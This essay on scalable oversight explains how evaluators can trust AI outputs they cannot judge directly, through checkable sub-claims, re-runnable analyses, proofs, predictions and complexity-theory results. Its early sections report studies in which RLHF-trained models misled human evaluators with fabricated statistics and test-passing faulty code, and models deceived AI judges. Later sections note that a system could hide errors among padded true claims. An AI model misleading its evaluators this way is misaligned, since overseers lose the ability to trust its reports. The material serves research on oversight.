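# Checkable outputs as a basis for trusting AI that exceeds its evaluators

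## What a checkable output is and why evaluators need one

A checkable output is something that an AI system supplies with its conclusion and that a less capable evaluator can test without judging the conclusion itself. The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety that studies how people can supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do. It is especially relevant to public questions, such as whether a policy works or a technology is safe, because a government, court or regulator has to act on the answer and many other people are affected by what it does.

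Suppose a transport ministry asks an AI system whether lowering the speed limit in towns to 30 km/h would save lives, and the system returns a two-hundred-page report concluding that it would. The official who must accept or reject the report is its evaluator, meaning the person or body that must decide and is less able than the AI on the question. She could not have worked out the answer herself, so finding the report persuasive tells her little, because an AI that reasons better than she does might have persuaded her just as well with a wrong report. Her approval is evidence that the answer is true only to the extent that she would have rejected a false one.

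### What approval measures

The usual way of training AI systems makes this worse, at least in principle. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This rewards the model for winning raters' approval, which matches correctness only to the extent that raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they can't, the model can score higher by becoming more convincing.

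Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. These evaluators could read both the story and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The evaluators had not put in less effort, but the trained models produced fabricated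 statistics and quotations that sounded right, and some of their faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on these figures. Chandna and colleagues re-ran the code and found that the software cut each story so short during training that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the story. Neither model therefore had much chance to learn what was correct, which left persuasion as the way to earn reward. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose over training from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They do not dispute the general risk, which they say has already appeared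 in products that companies tuned on user feedback. Wen's team told them that the reward model's limited view was deliberate and was meant to represent raters with too little time to read.

The 2024 numbers are therefore a poor estimate of how far ordinary RLHF misleads people. After the repair, the reward model could see the story, and training for approval made the model more accurate. An evaluator facing a more capable AI often lacks such evidence, like the reward model without the story. The parallel is limited, because when Chandna and colleagues withheld the story again but kept the newer model, that model learned little and its accuracy did not fall as its score rose.

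Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models trained to please an AI judge could learn to score well by deceiving it, so replacing human evaluators with an AI judge does not by itself prevent deception. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 participants on 707 political issues. They found that the training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate.

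### Four things an evaluator can test

If approval is a weak signal, evaluators need other evidence. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI outperforms human knowledge in an area, evaluation has to shift from the accuracy of outputs to qualities such as testability and the consistency of the reasoning. They want a system to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, and they warn against accepting a plausible explanation written to fit an answer the system has already chosen. Such an explanation can persuade evaluators without giving them a way to test the answer. A checkable output must be one that evaluators can test and that could fail the test. It comes in four main forms.

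A sub-claim is a single statement from a longer argument that a person can judge true or false without the rest of the argument. For example, the ministry's report might state that road deaths in a named city fell by a fifth in the two years after the city lowered its speed limit, and a clerk can look that up.

A re-runnable analysis is a calculation that comes with its data, code and instructions, together called a reproducibility package. An analyst who could not have designed the study can still rerun the calculation and check whether it gives the same number.

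Formal proofs are arguments written in a language strict enough for software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, to check every step. They suit claims that are entirely mathematical, for instance that a program for timing traffic lights can never show green to two crossing streams of traffic at once.

A prediction is a statement about something nobody has yet observed, specific enough to turn out wrong. For example, the report could give a predicted number of injuries for the first ten towns to change their limits, and the ministry could check it by counting the injuries after a year.

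Some further terms help avoid overstating what these checks show. Decomposition means splitting an argument into sub-claims and the inferences that connect them, both of which need checking. In data analysis, reproduction means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis, whereas replication means testing the same claim on new data. Robustness is the degree to which a result survives other defensible analyses of the same data. Each such analysis is a specification, a complete set of choices about sample, variables, model and method of inference. A multiverse analysis runs all or many of the defensible specifications and reports the spread of results. The ministry's figure might reproduce exactly and still disappear when someone drops one unusual year from the sample.

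### Soundness and completeness

A check's soundness is the degree to which it rejects false answers, and its completeness is the degree to which it accepts true ones.

Suppose an AI claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. An evaluator could accept such claims only when the number is even. For numbers above 2, this check is sound, meaning it never accepts a false claim, because no even number above 2 is prime. But it is very incomplete, because it rejects true claims about odd numbers, including 8,051. A better check is to ask the AI for two smaller numbers whose product is 8,051. If it supplies 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to confirm the claim. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer quick to confirm. This check never accepts a false claim, and it accepts every true one for which the AI supplies the factors.

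An evaluator's approval is also a check and can be scored in the same way. If a check accepts a share *c* of true answers and rejects a share *s* of false ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is true by *c*/(1 − *s*). In Wen and colleagues' first reading task, *s* fell from 59.0% to 34.9% after training. If we assume, for illustration, that evaluators accepted 80% of true answers throughout, their approval would have roughly doubled the odds before training and raised them by less than a quarter afterwards. An answer that started with an even chance of being true would, once approved, have been about 66% likely to be true before training and about 55% likely afterwards.

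The same people applied the same check in both cases, but it became less sound because the answers had changed. This problem is general. For example, a few quick tests may catch most of the mistakes in a model's programs at first, but far fewer after the model has been trained to write programs that pass those tests.

How to trade soundness against completeness depends on how much harm a rejection does. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) preferred a method whose answers people can rely on, even if it leaves some questions unanswered. This favors soundness, which is reasonable when going without an answer does little harm. But if the ministry rejects a correct report because no check could confirm it, the old speed limit stays and people die unnecessarily. A report that fails an incomplete check is unconfirmed, but it may still be correct.

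### Truth, checks and public reliance

Discussions of trustworthy AI often conflate whether an answer is true, whether a check shows that it is true, and whether the public has reason to rely on the check. The speed limit case shows how these differ. A lower limit may save lives even though the available data cannot show it. Re-running the analysis may reproduce the stated number without showing that the limit caused the drop in deaths. Every sub-claim may be true while the report as a whole misleads, which is called paltering. And a check may settle the question for the analyst who ran it but give a bus driver in one of the towns no reason to believe the result, because he cannot find out who did the checking or what they would have said if it had failed.

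How much people trust a system is a poor guide to that last question. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. For some students it was right in all four opening conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot with the good record persuaded 95% of students in a fifth conversation, and the one with the bad record persuaded 61%. Without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. In a later experiment, also without feedback, the chatbot argued against correct answers that students held with great confidence. The always-wrong chatbot succeeded 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot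 was instructed to persuade and the students were undergraduates, so the percentages may not transfer to policy debates. The dependence on feedback is worrying because, as Jones and colleagues point out, people may never get any on political and historical questions.

People may rate a system lower for being accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of one assistant given different instructions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% on a test of truthfulness under user pressure, while the version with no special instructions scored 59.6%. In separate conversations, users found the more accurate version less satisfying and less trustworthy.

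### Why trust may become the limiting problem

Several writers on AI and public reasoning expect this mismatch to matter more as AI improves. Lukas Finnveden made much of the case in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. "Epistemics" here means the ways people and institutions come to know things. Finnveden expects AI to take over much of research and forecasting, and worries that the public will trust the results too much or too little. It is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, so progress on persuasion is easier.

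Forecasts become harder to check as their horizon lengthens. Questions about tomorrow's news resolve quickly and in huge numbers, so developers can train on the outcomes. Forecasts of one to twelve months provide less data, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning do well. Beyond a year, Finnveden expects developers to have no ground truth to train on, only human feedback. The proposed remedy is to run experiments with medium-range forecasts, including some in which a team deliberately makes the AI's advice subtly misleading. If that advice fools people, they should assume that a deceptive system could also fool them about the longer range.

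Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tools for finding out what is true. Two years earlier, the underlying models were too weak for such tools. Now the main constraint is the effort of building them, and AI is taking over more of that work. It remains hard to get people to trust the right tools, and to make sure the tools are accurate where truth is hard to verify. Coding agents became good partly because it is easy to check whether code works. There is no comparable check for whether a conceptual clarification clarifies anything or merely satisfies the reader. Forethought fears that tools could become less accurate without anyone noticing, and that an early, mediocre tool could keep the public's trust by recommending itself.

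This is a forecast, and its weakness is that good results on questions with known answers might justify trust on questions without them. In an earlier post, *Project ideas*, Finnveden suggested testing AI systems on questions whose answers they had never seen, as evidence that they report honestly and investigate well. The main question is how far that evidence extends. A record on short-range forecasts is some evidence of a system's general competence, but weaker evidence of how it behaves where nobody could ever catch it out. Forethought also grants that most tools can become fairly useful by relying on the general good sense of their underlying models, and expects the difficulty to matter when developers push for excellence. Even so, the experiment by Jones and colleagues gives the worry some support, because without feedback, trust was the same for a perfect record as for a hopeless one.

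Checkable outputs are a partial answer. Finnveden argues that people could become more sceptical of an AI's bare assertions and still believe a conclusion that rests on an argument broken into parts that someone has spot-checked.

The official at the ministry first needs to know when checking an answer takes less work than finding it. She can then break the report into claims, check them one by one, and separate the questions that allow a check from those that do not. If there are data, she re-runs the analysis and then tries other reasonable ones. If there is a formal proof, she runs it through a proof assistant. If there is neither, she may still be able to derive predictions from the report and test them. A report can pass all these checks and still mislead with true statements, so she also has to look for what it leaves out. Some researchers set AI systems to debate each other for this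 purpose. She will not do all this alone, so she will also have to rely on other people's checks, as courts have long relied on expert witnesses. Finally, the ministry has to decide whether to act on a result that it has verified but may not understand, and the bus driver has to decide whether to believe the ministry.

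## When checking an answer costs less than finding it

The official's plan makes sense only if checking what the AI supplies takes her less work than answering the question herself. Theoretical computer science has the clearest examples, along with some surprising results about how little an evaluator needs to read. But those results apply to precisely stated questions, and most of a ministry's questions aren't that precise.

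### Certificates and the class NP

Suppose a school must fit 60 exams into 10 sessions so that no pupil has two exams at once. There are 10<sup>60</sup> ways to assign the exams, far too many to try. But anyone can check a finished timetable in an afternoon by going through the pupils one at a time, so the timetable serves as a certificate that the exams fit.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains questions outside P, which would mean that some answers are easy to confirm but hard to find.

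The definition covers only yes answers. If the AI reports that the exams do not fit, it has no timetable to show, and no known kind of short certificate works in every such case. In public questions, too, a yes is often easier to check than a no. An AI can support the claim that a cheaper road design meets the safety code by producing the design, but to support the claim that no cheaper design meets the code, it would have to rule out every possible cheaper design.

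### Interactive proofs

An evaluator can sometimes confirm a claim by asking questions instead of reading a certificate. Suppose a colour-blind evaluator holds two balls that look identical to her, and an AI with a camera tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the colours differ, the AI can always answer correctly. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore give her very good evidence of a difference she cannot see. The method works only if the AI has no access to the result of the coin toss.

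This is an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that such questioning can settle every problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. That includes the claim that no exam timetable exists. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge are based partly on this theory. The system answering the questions may need enormous computing power, but the evaluator needs little. The question must be stated in exact mathematical form.

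### What spot checks can find

The official is more likely to check a sample of the two hundred pages than to read them all. If a share *p* of the steps in a long argument are flawed and she checks *n* of them at random, her chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When 5% of the steps are flawed, 59 checks give her a 95% chance of finding one, whether the argument has two thousand steps or two million.

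When one step in 1,000 is flawed, the same 59 checks have only about a 6% chance of finding a flawed step. If the argument has exactly 1,000 steps and one is flawed, she has to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

How much an error matters depends on how much the rest of the output relies on the faulty part. One wrong figure in a table of 1,000 may be harmless, but one invalid step can make a proof fail. A checker who finds nothing wrong in 59 randomly chosen steps has good evidence that fewer than 5% of the steps are flawed, but she can't conclude that the argument holds.

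The calculation also assumes that she recognises every flaw she looks at. If she recognises only half, her 95% chance falls to 78%. In Wen and colleagues' reading tasks, evaluators caught fewer than half of the wrong answers after the model's training.

Sampling works better over many reports. If a system puts one flawed step among 1,000 into each of 50 reports, checking 59 sampled steps in each will catch at least one of the flaws about 95% of the time. The ministry could then stop using the system, although it might already have acted on some of the other reports.

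### How a proof can make one flaw show up everywhere

Mathematics has a way around the weakness of spot checks. Suppose an argument is written as a long string of 0s and 1s that must obey 1,000 rules, each requiring certain entries to add up to an even number. If the string breaks only one rule, 59 spot checks would probably miss it.

The evaluator can test the rules in batches instead. She tosses a coin for each rule to decide whether it goes into the batch, then adds up the sums for the rules she picked. If the string obeys every rule, the total is even. If it breaks one rule, the total is odd whenever the batch includes that rule, which happens half the time. The chance is the same if it breaks several. Ten batches will therefore miss a bad string less than once in 1,000 attempts.

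Adding up a batch herself would mean reading much of the string, so she has the AI do the sums in advance and hand over a table that lists whether the total of each possible selection of entries is odd or even. She then looks up one value per batch. Changing a single entry in the string changes half the values in the table, so a flaw in one entry now affects half the places she might look. She must also test the table itself, which she does by picking two selections at random and checking whether their listed values agree with the value listed for the two combined.

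A full table for a long string would be impossibly large, and real proofs need more complicated rules than these. Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues overcame both problems in 1992 with a result now called the PCP theorem, short for "probabilistically checkable proofs". Anyone with a proof that a computer can check line by line can rewrite it, without making it unmanageably long, so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. She always accepts a correct proof, and she rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. She can repeat the test until she is satisfied.

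This method cannot check the ministry's report, because it needs every step to follow exact rules that a computer can turn into arithmetic. A sentence such as "the fall in deaths was too large to be explained by the mild winter" rests instead on a judgement about how much a mild winter could explain. Someone could translate the report into a formal language, but the official would then have to check that the translation meant the same thing. If the translation were perfect, the encoded proof would still show only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and it would pass every test even if the accident records were wrong.

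### Is checking easier outside mathematics?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, thinks that in nearly every field it is much easier to recognise good work than to produce it. If so, people can probably delegate difficult work to AI. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this intuition comes from a biased sample. Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so complexity theory only shows that checking is easier than finding in cases where checking is easy.

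Wentworth's counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied that an evaluator can reject an answer she cannot judge. If she asks for a program that halts and cannot tell whether the one she receives does, she can ask for a simpler one. Another reader added that verifying, in the theory, means checking a proof that comes with the answer, and that Wentworth's programmer supplies none. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two primes to get 8,051, but harder to recognise 8,051 as the product of two primes unless the factors come with it. Formal work also supports Christiano. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares finding true statements about a program with checking statements already supplied,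 and proves a precise version of the common belief that finding them is harder.

The halting example therefore fails against an evaluator who is free to reject. But this freedom reduces completeness, and how much depends on the task. A buyer can insist on a program that is plainly sound, because many programs do the same job. The official doesn't have that range of options, since there is only one true answer to whether lower speed limits save lives in a given country. She can ask for a clearer argument, but if all the good evidence is hard to judge, she will keep sending back correct reports.

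Wentworth (2024) also argues, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that close research on almost any household item, such as a keyboard or refrigerator, would reveal defects well worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these defects. Wentworth expects that research delegated to AI will likewise be bad in ways its buyers would not think to check.

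Christiano's side answers that checking only has to be easier than producing, not easy. A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults is still far better at choosing a refrigerator than at building one. This is a good defence of delegation in general, but it helps the official less, because she was never going to write the report herself. She needs to know whether she can tell a right report from a wrong one in the time she has, and checking could be a hundred times easier than writing the report and still be too hard for her.

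Neither side has much data on how often buyers miss serious defects. One reader replied to Wentworth that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever design. Wentworth agreed that the claim is testable but said that testing it would take a great deal of work, since it would require deep research into many different products.

The two came closest to a real test of their disagreement when they discussed software security. Christiano conceded that confirming a program has no security holes is very hard, but argued that confirming a hole is usually easy once someone points it out. Other AI systems could therefore search for flaws, and people could check what they found. Christiano had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay people could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained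 them. Wentworth replied that flaws nobody can recognise would also go unnoticed, so failing to find examples proves little. Christiano responded that in software one can settle the matter by carrying out the attack.

Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange when it comes to software, but a flaw in a policy report can't be demonstrated that way. If a second AI objects that drivers in the towns studied had already begun to slow down, the official can't confirm the objection by running a test and watching the report fail. Another reader also pointed out that finding and fixing one flaw after another never establishes that none remain.

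Some questions are hard for both the person answering and the person checking because the information needed to check the answer is missing. One example in the discussion under Wentworth's 2024 post is a biology paper. A reader can look for signs of clumsy fabrication or selective statistics, but cannot tell from the text alone whether the result is right. In another example, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that will be launched only once. The product fails, and a worker cannot find out whether his part caused the failure without a large investigation. Greater intelligence would not help much in either case without more evidence.

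### A historical fact that anyone can re-run

Claims about the world occasionally come with something close to a certificate. One example from October 2026 concerns the standards that secure much of the web.

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains that the main ones have the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, modulo a large prime, and that a badly chosen *b* could in principle make a curve easy to break. The standard derives *b* from a 160-bit "seed" with a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work back from a desired *b* to a seed. But someone could have tried many seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), gave no explanation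 for them. Suspicion was reasonable because the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds, remembered hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but could not recall the wording. He died in 2023. That year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the origin of the seeds, and the bounty remained open for three years.

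*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) recounts how an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model solved the problem by dropping the story about the joke and testing whether the seeds looked like the output of a random number generator from 1990s C libraries. In some seeds, every 32-bit block began with a zero bit. This would happen by chance only once in 5,810 cases, and it matches a generator that produces 31 bits at a time. The model reconstructed the generator's internal state for the other seeds and ran it backwards to its starting value, a clock reading.

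Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a short program that confirms this. It starts the generator from a given clock reading, draws 20 bytes at a time and tries each batch as a seed. With the reading for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd batch is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The match can't be a coincidence, because trying 8,000 batches for every second of 1997 and 1998 would cover only about 500 billion of the more than 10<sup>48</sup> possible seeds. An evaluator can check the match without knowing how the model found it.

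The re-run shows how the seeds were generated, which limits how much anyone could have manipulated them. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it would have had about 2<sup>30</sup> options (roughly a billion). The most worrying method that cryptographers had described for planting a weak curve needed 2<sup>70</sup> options, about a trillion times as many.

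Cook concludes that Solinas found the seeds in good faith. That is the most likely explanation, but the re-run does not show it. Valsorda found roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the rest. For P-256, the 876th batch would also have worked. Someone could also have run the program at many different times and kept the result they preferred. The motive matters less to the security of the curves than the limit on what a dishonest person could have achieved, but the re-run is only indirect evidence of whether the NSA behaved honestly.

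Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, published a prediction that finding the source would be devastating for the backdoor theory, even among people who know nothing about the mathematics of curves. The prediction was only partly right. Such people can see that the program prints the published number, but they still have to take an expert's word that a billion options are too few.

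### When a check costs as much as the study

The seeds were an unusually favourable case for checking, because a fixed procedure had produced them, the output was public and the procedure still exists. Nobody can re-run the last five years of traffic with the old speed limit. If the official doubts the report's data, someone has to collect new data, possibly as much as the original study needed.

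Suppose a group of towns has 100 road deaths a year in total, and the number varies from year to year only by chance. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm), confirming that a new limit cuts deaths by a fifth takes about three and a half years of records from before the change and as many from after it. Confirming a cut of one-twentieth takes about 61 years of records from before and 61 from after, or a much larger group of towns. These figures are the same even though the evaluator already knows what answer to expect.

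Checking a study can also be harder than doing it. If the study overestimated an effect, detecting the true, smaller effect takes more data. Researchers must follow about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of observing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Sometimes the original researchers had an opportunity that will not come again. If a city once allocated nursery places by lottery, economists can use existing tax records to compare the winners' and losers' earnings at age 40, but anyone testing the result on new children has to wait four decades.

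AI widens this gap because it makes such claims easier to find without making new data arrive faster. A system that can read every accident record in Europe might propose a hundred effects of road policy in a day, but confirming one could still take years of new accident data.

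## Breaking an argument into claims and checking each one

A clerk could confirm some statements in the ministry's report in five minutes, while others would take years. To treat them differently, the official first has to break the argument into separate claims.

The procedure is easier to follow with a shorter, invented report, in which an AI system advises a city to lower its speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. The key passage reads: "Police record 200 injuries a year here, most of them on streets with the 50 limit. Similar cities that lowered it saw far fewer. The change would prevent about 30 injuries a year, which is well worth the modest cost."

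### From a paragraph to a list

The evaluator first selects the statements that can be true or false. "Well worth" expresses a value judgement, so she lists it separately. "Far fewer" and "modest" are too vague to check, so she asks the AI for figures. Even specialists disagree about vague wording. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written news reports reached an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts can reasonably differ over what would support that.

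She then makes each statement stand alone, replacing "here" with the name of the city and "it" with the speed limit, and adding the years. Rewriting can change the meaning, and then she is checking something the AI never claimed. The risk seems modest when the text is simple. *VetScore* (2026) describes a hand check of 120 automatic decompositions of answers to veterinary questions. Eleven had problems, mostly minor, and five of those slightly changed the meaning.

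Next she writes out the inferences as claims. The passage infers what would happen in this city from what happened in similar ones, without stating that the effect carries over. Once that step is on the list, someone can dispute it. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that records such steps as it works. The agent can attach a factual statement only to a value that exists in its data or code, and it must list the premises and reasoning for every further conclusion. An auditor can then trace each conclusion back to the data, but the agent can still describe a number misleadingly or draw a bad inference from good premises.

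For the city, the list might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Sub-claim | Kind | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Police recorded an average of 200 road injuries a year in the city from 2021 to 2025. | Record | Look it up |
| 120 of those 200 happened on streets where the limit would change. | Record | Match the records to a map |
| In similar cities, the same change cut injuries on the affected streets by 25%. | Causal estimate | Examine the studies and their data |
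| The effect would be about the same in this city. | Inference | Compare streets, traffic and policing |
| The change would prevent about 30 injuries a year. | Forecast | Check the arithmetic now and count injuries later |
| New signs and markings would cost €2 million. | Cost figure | Ask contractors for quotes |
| The average car journey would take two minutes longer. | Forecast | Run a traffic model now and time journeys later |
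| Preventing 30 injuries a year justifies the money and the lost time. | Value judgement | No evidence can settle it |

The evaluator looks for evidence on each claim and marks it as supported, contradicted or undecided. She needs to be able to leave a claim undecided because a forced verdict on thin evidence may be wrong, which would make everything that depends on it wrong too.

Finally she recombines the verdicts, weighing each error by how much it changes the conclusion. If only 60 injuries a year happen on the affected streets, the forecast falls from 30 to 15, even though every other figure is right. A 10% error in the cost of the signs would hardly matter. The list also includes only what the AI wrote down, so the evaluator has to notice unstated assumptions herself, such as the assumption behind the forecast that traffic, and the injuries that come with it, will not move to other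 streets.

Each part of a statement can also pass its own check when the whole statement is false. Suppose the AI claims that injuries in a named city fell by 25% in the year after the city lowered its limit. One document confirms a 25% fall and another confirms the lower limit, but the fall came two years before the change. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) found that checking the who, what, when and where of a claim separately could lower an AI checker's accuracy by as much as 27.6 percentage points. Comparing the evidence with the full claim again before the verdict recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

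### How errors add up

Real reports contain far more than eight sub-claims. Suppose a conclusion needs 40 of them to be true, and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. On average two are wrong, and the chance that all 40 are right is only 13%. If a checker catches 90% of the errors, each sub-claim still has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and getting through. The chance that at least one error gets through is 1 − 0.995<sup>40</sup>, or about 18%. To reduce this to 5%, the checker would have to catch about 97% of the errors.

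False alarms add up as well. A checker who wrongly objects to 5% of true sub-claims would pass all 40 claims of a correct report only 13% of the time. If the official rejected every report that drew an objection, she would lose most of the correct ones, so she has to look into each objection.

These sums change if the errors are linked. Suppose the 40 sub-claims fall into four groups of ten, and each group relies on a single source, such as the police database. Each source has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a fault makes all ten claims wrong. A checker with independent evidence on each claim would almost certainly notice at least one of the ten errors, but if she looks the claims up in the same database, she will miss them all. The chance that at least one group is wrong is then about 19%, much the same as before, but the false claims now come in groups of ten, and all of them have passed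 the check. The same thing can happen when an AI checker has learned the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the report.

Padding a document with true claims can also mislead an evaluator who has time for only a few checks. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a document that is equally likely to be entirely reliable or to contain two false claims. A reviewer checks five claims at random and finds no errors. If the document has 10 claims, it is about 82% likely to be reliable. If someone adds 70 true claims, the document is more likely to pass the same check, but one that passes is only 53% likely to be reliable. To be 80% sure, the reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. A system trained to win approval could therefore learn to surround its errors with true statements, so the official has good reason to limit the length of the reports she accepts.

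### Automated claim checking

Software can now do much of this work. In *FActScore*, an early and influential example, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split the biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia, which supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts. Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so the team also automated the process, estimating the systems' scores with an error of less than 2%.

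The score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies roughly satisfy these assumptions, but the city's report satisfies none of them. The score also does not penalize omissions, so an AI can raise it by leaving out whatever it is unsure of.

SAFE, a checker from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with web searches. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model splits an answer into facts, searches for each one and judges it by the results. This works poorly on research reports, where the evidence is often spread through a long document and no single passage states the claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on claims from AI-written research reports. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly and confirmed only 41% of those labeled as supported.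 A new checker, which asked detailed follow-up questions about each document it found, judged 83.4% correctly with the same underlying model and 87.2% with a stronger one. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels after seeing earlier verdicts from the same checker. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, the new checker agreed with the existing labels 84.6% of the time.

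Huang and colleagues also hid claims with known answers among those they gave PhD-level specialists to check in their own fields. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly at first. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and reasons from increasingly good AI checkers, they judged 90.9% correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims were false, far more than in an ordinary report, so the scores mostly reflect how well people spot errors. The specialists seldom adopted an AI checker's mistake. But in the published breakdown, they stayed wrong whenever both they and the checker had started out wrong, as the arithmetic on linked errors would suggest.

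Finding the right evidence remains difficult. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), accuracy on the same claims was 11 to 31 points lower when the checker had to work with full document stores. Further searching by an AI agent corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong.

Some checkers avoid this problem by certifying fewer claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers written by AI research agents, in which a number may be real but come from the wrong experiment. Its rule-based checker certifies a number only when the surrounding text identifies the matching result. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 certified claims to their source, but the checker left many other claims unverified.

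### When splitting a claim helps

Splitting a claim does not always make the verdict more accurate. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied when it does. They split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five news events into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the passages in news articles relevant to each one. A language model then judged the original rumours with different kinds of help. The study scored these verdicts by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising true and false claims.

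| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

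Splitting a claim clearly helped only when the model had both matching evidence and correct verdicts. The gain from correct verdicts alone could be due to chance. With unreliable verdicts and unsorted evidence, the model did much worse than it did without splitting. On a larger set of claims from many fields, splitting without verdicts or matching evidence lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

The best result came when people had already picked out the right passages and judged every sub-claim, which is rarely the case for an evaluator. Akhter and colleagues also favour models that abstain when unsure, but their evidence for this is mixed. A model that abstained on 35% of sub-claims led to almost the same final score as one that abstained on 16%, despite being worse at judging them. But its results varied widely between runs, and it recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims.

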